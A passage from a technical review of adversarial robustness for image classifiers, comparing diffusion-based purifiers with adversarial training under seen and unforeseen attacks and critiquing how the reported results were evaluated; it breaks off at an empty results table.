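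PurSAMERE was tested on much larger samples but with weaker attacks. Hoang and colleagues used only BPDA. In Du and colleagues' tests, DiffPure kept 86.1% accuracy under BPDA but only 42.8% under exact gradients. The energy-based purifier in those tests is more like PurSAMERE, because it also improves an image by following gradients for many steps, and its accuracy was 49.8% under BPDA and 6.1% under exact gradients. Checkpointing should make an exact-gradient attack on PurSAMERE possible, but until someone tries one, 69.1% is a loose upper bound on its accuracy under attack.

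PurSAMERE also lacks some of the convenience of an add-on, because Hoang and colleagues trained the classifier on purified images as well as ordinary ones. Clean accuracy was 85.7% at the setting with the best robust accuracy. A smaller search area raised clean accuracy to 91.2% but cut robust accuracy to 48.2%.

### Slow tests and small samples

An exact attack on DiffPure takes so much computation that few groups can run it on many images. With 100 attack steps, 20 purifications per step and 100 denoising steps per purification, it calls the diffusion model 200,000 times for one image, not counting the backward passes. Du and colleagues needed about 18 minutes per image, and a full experiment on 510 images took nine days. At that rate, the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 would take almost six months. Lee and Kim's approximation took about four minutes per image on the same hardware.

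Robust accuracy measured on a small sample is imprecise. For a robust accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 12 points with 64 images, 9 with 128, 6 with 256, 4 with 512 and 1 with 10,000. All nine of DiffAttack's results for DiffPure are exact multiples of 1/64, so its sample may have been as small as 64 images. The choice of images can also change the result considerably. In Du and colleagues' tests, PGD with 50 purifications left an average robust accuracy of 56.7% on their set of 60 images and 41.8% on the larger set.

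It would therefore be a mistake to put these figures straight into a ranking of AutoAttack scores for adversarially trained networks. The samples differ, and so does the strength of the attack. Lee and Kim tested both kinds of defence with both attacks, using a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best adversarially trained network in the comparison | 87.5% | 66.0% | 63.4% |
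| DiffPure | 90.1% | 46.8% | 63.6% |
| Lee and Kim's eight-round purifier | 90.2% | 55.8% | 70.5% |

When each defence is judged by the attack that hurts it most, adversarial training leads DiffPure by almost 17 points and the eight-round purifier by almost eight. Under AutoAttack alone, DiffPure matches adversarial training and the eight-round purifier is seven points ahead, but that comparison favours the purifiers because AutoAttack is the stronger of the two tests only for the adversarially trained network. For L2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, DiffPure and the best adversarially trained network of this size are within a point of each other when each is judged by its most damaging attack.

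On ImageNet, Lee and Kim's purifier had a robust accuracy of 42.2%, compared with 39.1% for the best adversarially trained ResNet-50. That lead may not hold against attacks that use exact gradients. In the same comparison, Lee and Kim measured DiffPure, another diffusion purifier, at 38.7%, but Du and colleagues later reduced it to 22% on a sample of 100 images.

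## Attacks of a kind the defence was not built for

Nearly all the attacks described so far change each pixel value slightly, within an L-infinity or L2 budget that the designers knew in advance. An attacker can also warp an image, shift its colours, blur it or cover part of it with a patch. These attacks are unseen in the sense that they differ in kind, and supporters of purification think they show its main advantage. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, argue that adversarial training fits a network to the attacks used in training. A diffusion purifier's training uses no attacks, so the purifier should cope better with new ones.

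But diffusion purifiers have failed against attackers who computed gradients through them, so whether the attacker did this matters in each test below.

### ImageNet-UA

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a test suite called ImageNet-UA to measure how far adversarial training carries over to other attacks. It has six:

- L1, which limits the sum of all the changes to pixel values;
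- Elastic, which moves pixels short distances along a smooth field of arrows, so that the picture looks slightly warped;
- JPEG, which changes the frequency coefficients that JPEG compression uses;
- Fog, which lays a cloudy pattern over the image;
- Snow, which adds flakes whose brightness and direction the attacker chooses;
- Gabor, which covers the image with striped noise.

In every case the attacker uses gradients to choose the distortion's settings, so the Fog attack applies the most damaging fog it can find. Random fog of the same kind does much less harm.

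Kang and colleagues trained 48 ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, using eight attacks (these six, L-infinity and L2) at various sizes. They then attacked each network directly for 200 steps, aiming at a random wrong class. Their score for a network $M$ under an attack $A$ is

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

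where Acc is the network's accuracy at attack size $\varepsilon_k$, and ATA is the best accuracy at that size among networks trained against $A$ itself. A score of 100 therefore means that the network did as well as networks trained for the attack. For Gabor, those networks averaged 61.5% accuracy over the six sizes, so a score of 50 means about 31%.

The table gives sizes on the 0–255 scale. The last column is the average score over the six attacks in the suite:

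| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | L-infinity score | L2 score | Average over the suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| L2, 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Adversarial training also helps against kinds of attack not used in training, though networks trained for a particular attack do much better against it. In tests by Kang and colleagues, L2 training more than tripled the average score and brought large gains against every attack except Fog. Their conclusion that current defences give little robustness to unforeseen attacks therefore seems too harsh.

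Harder L-infinity training can lower the average score. Raising the size from 4 to 16 added 17 points to the L-infinity score but took almost five off the average, so a designer who tested only with L-infinity attacks would have picked the wrong network. The loss of clean accuracy doesn't fully explain the drop, because the L2 network in the last row has similar clean accuracy and an average 13 points higher.

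### A harder version of the suite

In 2023, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rewrote *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), with mostly new attacks and the full set of ImageNet classes. The new version keeps the original title and listing date. It has eight main attacks. Elastic, JPEG, Snow and Gabor remain from the original, and the others are Wood (rings like wood grain), Glitch (bands of shifted colour), Kaleidoscope (coloured polygons) and Pixel (coarse blocks). The new score is the average accuracy under all eight at a medium size. Designers may not train on these attacks, and they must let the attacker compute gradients.

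| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | L-infinity attack, 4/255 | Average over eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50 | L2, budget of 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-base | L-infinity, 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | Ordinary | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2 | Ordinary | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

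The L2-trained ResNet-50 beats the L-infinity one by 3.9 points, so Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline. Nearly all of that lead comes from the JPEG attack, where the L2 network scores 39.7% and the L-infinity network 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, they average 10.2% and 10.4% respectively. On CIFAR-10 with 50 million synthetic training images, L2 and L-infinity training also scored about the same, at 51.2% and 51.5%. L2 training had a much broader advantage in the original suite.

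The best network in the table, DINOv2, had no adversarial training and learned from a very large collection of unlabelled images. Adversarial training still helps when the architecture stays the same. An ordinary ConvNeXt of the same generation and apparently the same size as the robust version averages 9.7%, with 83.8% clean accuracy. The robust version more than doubles that average but loses almost eight points of clean accuracy. On some attacks, though, a good ordinary network does better. ConvNeXt-V2-large keeps 39.1% accuracy under Elastic and 16.1% under Kaleidoscope, compared with 23.8% and 2.5% for the robust ConvNeXt-base.

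Data augmentation can improve robustness to unseen attacks without the usual loss of clean accuracy. PixMix blends training images with patterned pictures such as fractals. When Kaufmann and colleagues combined it with L-infinity adversarial training at 4/255 on CIFAR-10, average accuracy against unseen attacks rose from 37.3% to 45.1%, and clean accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.4%. PixMix on its own averaged only 15.0% against unseen attacks, so most of the robustness still came from adversarial training.

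### Training against several norms

The obvious way to defend against more kinds of attack is to train against more of them. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, attacked each training image under every chosen norm and trained on the altered copy with the highest loss. They also proved that, in a simple task much like the one Tsipras and colleagues used, increasing robustness to one type of change can reduce robustness to another. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, chose the norm at each step of the attack, using whichever one raised the loss most.

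Kang and colleagues tried Tramèr and Boneh's method on ImageNet-UA and found almost no benefit. Training on both L-infinity changes of 8 and L2 changes of 2,400 gave an average score of 50.8, compared with 50.7 for L2 alone. Clean accuracy was almost the same, but the computation roughly doubled, since by the earlier count two ten-step attacks take about 44 forward passes per image instead of 23.

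When the attacks were less similar, training on both gave worse results than training on one. A network trained only on Elastic changes of size 4 scored 81 against Elastic attacks. Adding L-infinity changes of size 8 to its training lowered that score to 65 without improving its score of 35 against L-infinity attacks. Training on L-infinity and L1 together was also worse than training on L1 alone, even against L-infinity attacks.

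A more complex method, the Meta Noise Generator, trains a second network to produce useful training noise for several norms. Kaufmann and colleagues report that it averaged 51.1% accuracy over unseen attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with 21.4% for the best single-norm baseline. The 21.4% figure is puzzling because elsewhere they give 41.5% and 45.8% for single-norm networks on the same dataset. Against those figures, the gain is between five and ten points. The 2025 version of *Generalist++* also extends its averaging of separately trained copies to several norms.

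### Perceptual adversarial training

Norms are a crude measure of how different two pictures look. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2021) replaced them in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* with LPIPS, the estimate of visual difference that the low-frequency attack on DiffPure also used. A budget that covers every change people would barely notice should include small warps and colour shifts as well as pixel noise.

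*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) reports a trade-off for ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. Raising the perceptual budget from 0.5 to 1 increased accuracy under a spatial attack, which moves pixels slightly, from 5.8% to 64.5%. But it lowered clean accuracy from 86.6% to 71.6% and accuracy under L-infinity attacks at 8/255 from 38.8% to 28.7%.

Training with the wider budget did not guarantee robustness to perceptual attacks either. A stronger attack with a perceptual budget of 0.5, half that used in training, reduced the network's accuracy to 9.8%. The training attack had presumably missed many of the most damaging changes.

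On a 100-class version of ImageNet-UA, perceptual training averaged 26.2% accuracy, against 22.6% for the best network trained on a single norm. The spatial and colour attacks are also not fully "unseen", because, as Dai and colleagues point out, the perceptual budget already contains a large share of them. Widening the threat model is useful, but it means the network has trained on changes similar to these attacks.

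### When robustness carries over

Dai and colleagues also tried to explain when a network trained against one attack should resist another. Let $S(x)$ be the altered versions of an image $x$ that training allows for, and $T(x)$ the versions available to the attacker. They call the attacker unforeseen if $T(x)$ contains everything in $S(x)$ and more. If the network was trained against L-infinity changes, an attacker with a larger L-infinity budget fits this definition, as does one who can choose between L-infinity changes and warps.

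They split the network into a part $h$, which turns an image into a list of features, and a part $g$, which turns those into class scores. The variation of the features over a set of changes $N$ is

$$V(h,N) = \mathbb{E}_x \max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)} \|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2$$

or how far apart an attacker can push the features of two versions of the same image. Their theorem limits the extra loss that the new attacker can cause:

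$$L_T(f)-L_S(f) \le \rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

Here $L_T$ and $L_S$ are the average worst-case losses under the two sets of changes. The constant $\sigma$ limits how fast the scores can change with the features, and $\rho$ limits how fast the loss can change with the scores.

The proof uses the fact that the unaltered image $x$ belongs to both sets, so the worst loss in $S(x)$ is at least the loss on $x$. The features of the worst image in $T(x)$ can't be further from those of $x$ than the largest distance within $T(x)$. Multiplying that distance by $\sigma$ and $\rho$ gives the most the loss can rise.

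A designer who doesn't know $T$ can't measure $V(h,T)$. Dai and colleagues therefore look for an expansion function $s$, a rule that limits the unknown variation in terms of the known one:

$$V(h,T) \le s(V(h,S))$$

If such a rule exists, features that hardly move under the training attack can't move much under the new one. The rule provably exists when $h$ is linear, both attacks are bounded by norms, and $h$ doesn't shrink some directions vastly more than others. If training uses only unaltered images, $V(h,S)$ is zero for every network, so the rule generally doesn't exist.

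The evidence for real networks is experimental. Dai and colleagues measured both variations for 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 for each training norm, and found that a linear function with a fairly small slope bounded one variation in terms of the other. But they tested only changes of norm or budget. A network's features could be stable under pixel noise but unstable under warps, and the slope would then be too steep to be useful. Dai and colleagues also say that the bounds can be loose.

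Their training method adds the known variation, multiplied by a weight, to the usual adversarial loss. The results below are for CIFAR-10. In the last three columns an image counts as correct only if it also survives the training attack, and "all attacks" adds a larger L-infinity budget of 12/255 and a colour attack:

| Network and training attack | Variation penalty | Clean accuracy | Training attack | L2, budget of 1 | Spatial | All attacks |
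|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, L2 | No | 88.5% | 66.7% | 34.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-18, L2 | Yes | 85.2% | 67.4% | 40.7% | 34.4% | 11.8% |
| ResNet-18, L-infinity | No | 82.8% | 47.5% | 24.9% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| ResNet-18, L-infinity | Yes | 72.9% | 48.8% | 24.4% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| WideResNet-28-10, L-infinity | No | 85.9% | 49.9% | 20.9% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| WideResNet-28-10, L-infinity | Yes | 72.7% | 49.9% | 22.3% | 25.3% | 14.7% |

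The penalty helped most against the spatial attack, which the linear theory doesn't cover, and did little for L-infinity networks against L2 attacks. The WideResNet lost 13 points of clean accuracy, and an attacker free to choose among the attacks still fooled it on 85% of images. The colour attack was weak. Adding it to the training attack didn't lower accuracy for any of the four L-infinity networks in the table.

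Measuring the variation requires a second attack during training, which moves two copies of each image apart. If that attack takes ten steps, it adds about 40 forward passes per image to the 23 that ordinary PGD training uses, not counting the extra work of updating the weights.

The penalty was more useful with perceptual training. At a perceptual budget of 0.5, it raised accuracy under the worst of four attacks (L-infinity, L2, spatial and colour) from 2.1% to 24.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1%. Doubling the budget without the penalty raised accuracy under attack to 27.8% but cut clean accuracy to 71.6%. The penalty with a budget of 0.5 is the best compromise among these methods, though the model still mislabelled about three in four attacked images.

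### Purifiers against the same kinds of attack

Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. DiffPure kept 70.0% accuracy under L-infinity attacks at 8/255, 70.9% under L2 attacks with a budget of 1, and 55.0% under the spatial attack. A network trained on L-infinity attacks kept 49.0%, 19.2% and 4.8% against the same three attacks. A network trained on the spatial attack kept 53.9% against that attack, slightly less than DiffPure, and had almost no resistance to the other two.

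The attacker in this comparison accounted for the purifier, but used the adjoint gradients that later turned out to be too weak. In tests by Du and colleagues, exact gradients cut DiffPure's L-infinity accuracy from about 70% to 43%. If its accuracy under the other two attacks fell by as much, DiffPure would keep roughly 43% under the L2 attack and 27% under the spatial one, still well ahead of the L-infinity network. There is no particular reason to expect equal falls, but the comparison gives the claim for purification some support.

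Spatial attacks, which warp the image, should be hard for a purifier to undo. Random noise can drown out small changes to pixel values, but a slightly bent edge looks about as natural as a straight one, so a diffusion model is unlikely to straighten it. Nie and colleagues did get their lowest result against the spatial attack, and results on larger images are much worse.

NAPPure, a purifier from 2025, was an attempt to deal with changes other than added noise. It searches for a clean image together with the settings of a distortion, such as a blur or a warp, that would turn that image into the input. The search penalises a poor match with the input and also an implausible distortion. Its designers tested it on 512 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50:

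| Attack | No defence | DiffPure | NAPPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 11.3% | 20.8% | 21.5% |
| Patch over 5% of the image | 7.8% | 43.0% | 48.1% |
| Warp | 0% | 7.8% | 21.5% |
| Added noise, 4/255 | 0% | 46.9% | 60.2% |

DiffPure hardly protects against the warp, and NAPPure, which was built for such changes, still fails on more than three quarters of the images. Neither adds much protection against blur. DiffPure does far better against patches, perhaps because adding noise and then removing it can erase small details, but the patch was always in the centre of the image.

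It isn't clear how fully these attacks took the purifiers into account. DiffPure's 46.9% under added noise is well above the 38.7% that Lee and Kim measured for it on ImageNet, and more than twice the 22% that Du and colleagues got with exact gradients. The attacks were therefore probably weaker than the best available, and the other figures may also be too high.

NAPPure also loses much of what makes purification attractive, which is that it does not depend on the type of attack. On ImageNet, it uses 10 search steps for added noise and 100 for the other types. The NAPPure paper reports good results against blur as long as the attacker's blur is no wider than the defence assumes. On traffic signs, accuracy under patch attacks fell from 85.2% with patches of 5 by 5 pixels to 68.0% with patches of 9 by 9. A version for smaller images shares settings across attack types, but the designer still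 has to list the kinds of distortion in advance.

### Changing frequencies instead of pixels

A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which says how strong it is, and a phase, which says where its peaks fall. Amerehi and Healy let the attacker alter either or both, and optionally the pixels too:

$$x' = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\left(M\,\delta_{\mathrm{mag}}\; e^{i(\phi+\delta_{\mathrm{phase}})}\right) + \delta_{\mathrm{pixel}}$$

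Here $M$ and $\phi$ are the magnitudes and phases of the original image, the three $\delta$ terms are the attacker's changes, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image. The attack also keeps magnitudes and pixel values in their valid ranges. Changing a phase shifts a wave across the whole image, so the attack can spread over many pixels without looking like random noise.

Amerehi and Healy compared DiffPure, with a stopping time of 0.15, with adversarially trained networks on 512 ImageNet images:

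| Change | ResNet-50, adversarially trained | ResNet-50 with DiffPure | ViT-B, adversarially trained | ViT-B with DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 29.5% | 63.9% | 63.3% | 74.0% |
| Magnitude | 48.1% | 68.8% | 65.4% | 76.4% |
| Phase | 49.6% | 67.8% | 66.0% | 75.2% |
| All three | 29.5% | 64.1% | 63.1% | 73.8% |

Purification also gave higher clean accuracy. A ResNet-50 scored 70.9% with DiffPure and 63.9% with adversarial training, while ViT-B, a transformer, scored 77.7% and 67.8% respectively.

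But the two defences almost certainly faced different attackers. The formula for the attack's loss is

$$\lambda\,\ell_2(x',x) - \sum_k y_k \log f_k(x')$$

where $f_k$ is the classifier's probability for class $k$ and $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise. No purifier appears in it. (The formula's second term would in fact have to change sign for the attack to raise the classification loss as the text describes, so this looks like a slip.) The setup does mention a method for computing gradients through the diffusion process, which leaves a little room for doubt, but the results point the same way as the formula. With a third network, Swin-B, and a stopping time of 0.125, accuracy was 78.3% on purified clean images and 78.9% on purified images that had been attacked at the pixel level. An attack that leaves accuracy slightly higher than on clean images was probably not aimed at the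 purifier.

For an adversarially trained network, by contrast, the classifier in the formula is the entire defence. The ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 63.9% on clean inputs to 29.5% under attack, which suggests that the attacker did use its gradients. The comparison is therefore between an attacker with full information about the adversarially trained network and one who ignored half of the system with the add-on defence.

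The attack has no fixed budget either. Its first term penalises distortion, so it favours the smallest change that fools the classifier, and purification removes such changes most easily. The test is good evidence that DiffPure removes frequency changes made by an attacker unaware of it. But *DiffBreak*'s low-frequency attack, which did follow gradients through the purifier, reduced DiffPure's accuracy on ImageNet to zero.

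### Using one purifier to attack another

Real attackers may not know which purifier a system uses. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this protects the system. The attacker uses one purifier's gradients to compute adversarial examples, then submits them to a system with a different purifier, without getting any gradients or answers from that system.

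The attack is PGD with gradients averaged over random purifications, and the stand-in is a fairly simple diffusion purifier. The targets were eight others:

- three basic ones, namely a mean filter, Gaussian noise with filtering, and JPEG compression;
- five diffusion purifiers, including DiffPure and MimicDiffusion.

The attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. Wang and colleagues counted only images that every system had classified correctly before the attack, so ordinary mistakes don't inflate the figure. They also kept the budget small because the distortion alone can lower accuracy at 16/255, a common budget in such tests.

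An average over eight purifiers is a rough measure, and the three basic ones would be easy to attack in any case. The attacker also knew the classifier, because Wang and colleagues used the same one behind every purifier to isolate the purifier's effect. They reply that knowing the classifier doesn't guarantee success, since attacks computed on weak purifiers worked poorly against the stronger diffusion models. That is fair, but an operator whose classifier and purifier are both private would probably be harder to attack than 80.4% suggests.

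Adversarially trained networks share weaknesses too. Wang and colleagues found that attacks can transfer better between two robust networks of different designs than between a robust network and an ordinary one of the same design. Because robust networks are harder to fool in general, the researchers divide the transfer success rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the target. For example, if a transferred attack fools a network on 20% of images and a direct attack does so on 40%, the normalised rate is 0.5. They call the risk already severe for purifiers, citing the 80.4% average, and warn that better attacks may expose defences that are now stronger in the same way.

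They didn't test whether attacks transfer from adversarially trained networks to purifiers or the other way round. Among purifiers, though, an attacker can use a public model in place of a private one, much as attackers used their own autoencoders against MagNet. Tests in which the attacker doesn't know about the defence, such as the frequency study, are therefore a poor guide even for an operator who keeps the purifier secret.

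### Does purification generalise better?

The table compares these results. The attacks on adversarially trained networks used those networks' own gradients. Attack budgets differ between some cells, particularly for warps, so only large differences in the results are meaningful.

| Kind of attack | Adversarially trained networks | Diffusion purifiers | Did the attacker take the purifier into account? |
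|---|---|---|---|
| L2 of 1, CIFAR-10 | 19–25% after L-infinity training | 71% | Yes, with weak gradients |
| Spatial, CIFAR-10 | 2–5% after L-infinity training, 65% after perceptual training | 55% | Yes, with weak gradients |
| Warp, ImageNet | 12% for ResNet-50, 24% for ConvNeXt-base | 8% for DiffPure, 21% for NAPPure | Unclear |
| Colour, CIFAR-10 | 47–50%, the same as under the training attack | No figure, but Nie and colleagues expect failure | Not tested |
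| Blur, ImageNet | No comparable test | 21% for both | Unclear |
| Patch, ImageNet | No comparable test | 43% for DiffPure, 48% for NAPPure | Unclear |
| Snow, ImageNet | 15–16% for ResNet-50, 30% for ConvNeXt-base | No comparable test | Not tested |
| Magnitude and phase, ImageNet | 41% for ResNet-50 | 67% for ResNet-50 | Almost certainly not |
| Smooth low-frequency changes, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 3% | Yes, with corrected gradients |

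Networks trained on L-infinity attacks generalise badly to warps, as is commonly claimed, and the usual remedies recover only part of the loss. The evidence for the other half of the claim, that purifiers generalise well, comes mainly from tests in which the attacker ignored the purifier or had poor gradients. In the one comparison where the attacker had good gradients for both kinds of defence, both failed almost completely.

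Training a purifier without attacks doesn't guarantee that it will handle unseen ones either. Purifiers trained with adversarial examples, such as AToP in the next section, lack even that advantage, and PRN shows the danger of learning from one algorithm's patterns. DiffPure avoids that danger, but its noise works better against some changes than others. For example, adding noise to a warped image doesn't straighten it.

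DiffPure may keep a real advantage when the attack's norm changes, since its reported lead there is very large. A proper test would run a suite such as ImageNet-UA, whose attacks are all differentiable, using exact gradients through the purifier. Du and colleagues needed nine days to run one attack on 510 small images, so the eight main attacks would take more than two months on the same hardware.

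## Combining the two, and defences with a mathematical guarantee

The simplest combination puts a purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) tried this on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*. Robust accuracy rose but clean accuracy fell, probably because each defence adds its own errors on clean images. Other combinations each try to avoid a different drawback.

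### Adversarial training for the purifier

AToP leaves the classifier unchanged and trains the purifier on adversarial examples. Each image passes through three parts:

1. A random transform $t$ adds noise and blanks out patches that cover about a quarter of the image.
2. A GAN $g$, already trained to fill in missing parts of pictures, restores the image.
3. The classifier $f$ labels the result.

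Lin and colleagues then train the GAN further with the loss

$$L_{\text{GAN}} + 0.1\,\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(g(t(x+\delta))),\,y\big)$$

The first term keeps the GAN's output realistic and close to its input. The second is the adversarial training loss of Mądry and colleagues applied to the whole system, but training changes only the purifier's weights. Unlike PRN, AToP uses the true labels and computes new adversarial examples as it trains, using the single-step fast gradient sign method.

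In the published formula, the first term compares the purified image with the attacked image, not the clean one, so only the second term trains the purifier to remove the attack. Lin and colleagues accept that some of the perturbation may remain, as long as the classifier still labels the image correctly.

With a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, this training raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.6% to 72.9% at 8/255. Clean accuracy was 90.6%. With a smaller classifier, the extra training raised clean accuracy from 84.2% to 90.0%, recovering much of the accuracy lost to the noise and missing patches.

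Lin and colleagues claim that AToP protects well against kinds of attack not used in training. With a ResNet-50, it kept 73.4% accuracy under L2 attacks with a budget of 1 and 56.4% under the spatial attack, compared with 70.9% and 55.0% for DiffPure. With only 512 images, these differences are too small to mean much.

The bigger problem is that AToP makes random choices, and AutoAttack is a weak test of random defences, even when it averages gradients. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, gave both AutoAttack and PGD exact gradients through DiffPure, averaged over 20 purifications. DiffPure kept 62.7% accuracy under AutoAttack but 42.2% under PGD. AToP's 72.9% could be too high by a similar amount.

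Lin and colleagues ran PGD with averaging, using L2 attacks with a budget of 1. After 20 steps, AToP kept 68.8% accuracy, compared with 63.1% for the same purifier without adversarial training. This 5.7-point gain is much smaller than the one measured with AutoAttack. Lee and Kim used ten times as many steps against DiffPure, and Lin and colleagues describe using BPDA's approximate gradients for this group of tests. A single GAN should be easy to differentiate exactly, so a stronger test is feasible.

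One result suggests that the purifier can overfit to its training attack. When the random transform removed patches but added no noise, accuracy with the trained purifier was 92.0% under the single-step attack but 36.7% under 20-step PGD. This resembles catastrophic overfitting in classifiers. Adding noise removed most of the gap in that experiment.

AToP avoids retraining the classifier, and it needs only one pass through the GAN per query. But training still requires generating attacks, and the computation grows quickly with the size of the purifier. Generating 1,000 images and training on them took 62 seconds with the GAN and 144 minutes with a diffusion model.

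### A diffusion model that learns to remove the attack

DiffPure relies on noise to make attacked and clean images nearly indistinguishable. Li and colleagues point out that they still differ at a moderate noise level, and that more noise would damage the image. ADBM (Adversarial Diffusion Bridge Model) instead trains the diffusion model to start from a noisy attacked image and end at the clean one.

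Let $x$ be the clean image, $\delta$ the attack, $z$ the random noise and $t^*$ the time at which purification starts. ADBM trains on images of the form

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha(t)}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t)}\,z + c(t)\,\delta, \qquad c(t) = \frac{\alpha(t^*)\,(1-\alpha(t))}{\sqrt{\alpha(t)}\,(1-\alpha(t^*))}$$

At $t = t^*$ the attack is present in full, scaled down by the same factor as the picture. As $t$ falls to 0, $c(t)$ also falls to 0 and the attack disappears. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ learns to predict the noise together with a share of the attack, by minimising

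$$\mathbb{E}\left\|\,z + \frac{c(t)}{\sqrt{1-\alpha(t)}}\,\delta - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right\|^2$$

Subtracting the prediction then removes some of both. When $\delta = 0$, this is the usual diffusion model training loss, so Li and colleagues could start from an existing model.

They compute each attack with three steps of PGD through the purifier and a frozen classifier. Because the noise is random, they would normally have to average many gradients, so they draw $z$ and $t$ once per training step and use the same values to compute the attack and update the weights. Dropping either of these choices, or computing the attack without the classifier, removed most of the method's advantage over DiffPure.

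They also prove that one denoising step would recover the clean image perfectly if the training loss reached zero. The loss can't reach zero, because no model can work out the exact noise from a noisy image alone, so the experiments are better evidence than this proof.

For those, Li and colleagues gave the attacker exact gradients through the purifier, with 200 steps of PGD and 20 purifications per step. The adversarially trained network faced AutoAttack, the stronger test for that family. All the systems use a WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10, and ADBM and the adversarially trained network both saw only L-infinity attacks in training:

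| Defence | Clean accuracy | L-infinity, 8/255 | L1, budget of 12 | L2, budget of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with synthetic images | 93.3% | 70.7% | 8.5% | 29.0% |
| DiffPure, five denoising steps | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM, five denoising steps | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

ADBM improves on DiffPure's robust accuracy by two to six points but loses about half a point of clean accuracy. The purifier figures have standard deviations of about two points, so the gain against L2 attacks is uncertain. However, Li and colleagues also found gains on three other datasets.

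The table also supports the claim that purifiers cope better with a change of norm. DiffPure's L2 accuracy is more than twice that of the adversarially trained network, and this evidence is stronger because the attacker had proper gradients. Training on L2 attacks would narrow the gap, but in the comparison by Lin and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained that way still had only 47.8% accuracy at this budget. Under the L-infinity attack that both defences were designed for, ADBM is 23 points behind adversarial training. On a 100-class version of ImageNet it is 25 points behind, at 25.2% against 50.3%.

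ADBM greatly reduces the computation per query. With a single denoising step it averaged 52.8% over the three attacks, compared with 53.5% for five steps. Classifying one image took 0.06 seconds on a consumer GPU, compared with 4.42 seconds for DiffPure with 100 steps. DiffPure also worked with one step. Nie and colleagues had found that deterministic denoising lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy by about 30 points under AutoAttack, but the difference was less than five points under the stronger attack of Li and colleagues. Most of the apparent benefit of random denoising seems to have come from testing with the weaker attack.

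The savings require more training. On CIFAR-10, ADBM trains for 30,000 steps of 128 images, which amounts to 3.8 million images, each with its own attack. An ordinary 120-epoch adversarial training run uses six million. But one ADBM purifier can serve several classifiers. A purifier trained with the WideResNet-70-16 and placed in front of a WideResNet-28-10 averaged 52.9%, almost the same as one trained for the smaller network.

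DBLP (2025) and one version of TARO (2026) also learn from attacks, but neither has yet faced as strong a test as ADBM.

### Mixing a robust classifier with an ordinary one

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, combine two finished classifiers without training either of them further. One is adversarially trained, and the other is an ordinary network with high clean accuracy. The system gives class $i$ the score

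$$\alpha\,p_i(x) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{1}[\,i = \hat{y}(x)\,]$$

where $p_i$ is the robust classifier's adjusted probability for the class and $\hat{y}$ is the ordinary classifier's label. The second term is $1-\alpha$ for that label and zero for every other class.

MixedNUTS relies on the fact that robust classifiers tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Ordinary classifiers under attack are often extremely confident in the wrong answer, so MixedNUTS uses only their predicted label. The ordinary classifier can override the robust one only if the robust classifier's probabilities for the two predicted labels differ by less than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$.

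For CIFAR-10, Bai and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.999$, which puts that limit at 0.001. With the raw probabilities, the ordinary classifier would hardly ever affect the result. So they first standardise the robust classifier's scores, push the lower ones towards zero and raise the result to a power. This turns low-confidence predictions into near ties and makes confident ones more confident. A search finds the adjustment's three parameters in about ten seconds, after an attack on 1,000 images that takes one to three hours on one GPU.

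Each cell below gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy under AutoAttack, at the usual L-infinity budgets:

| Dataset | Robust classifier alone | MixedNUTS | Ordinary classifier alone | Extra operations per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
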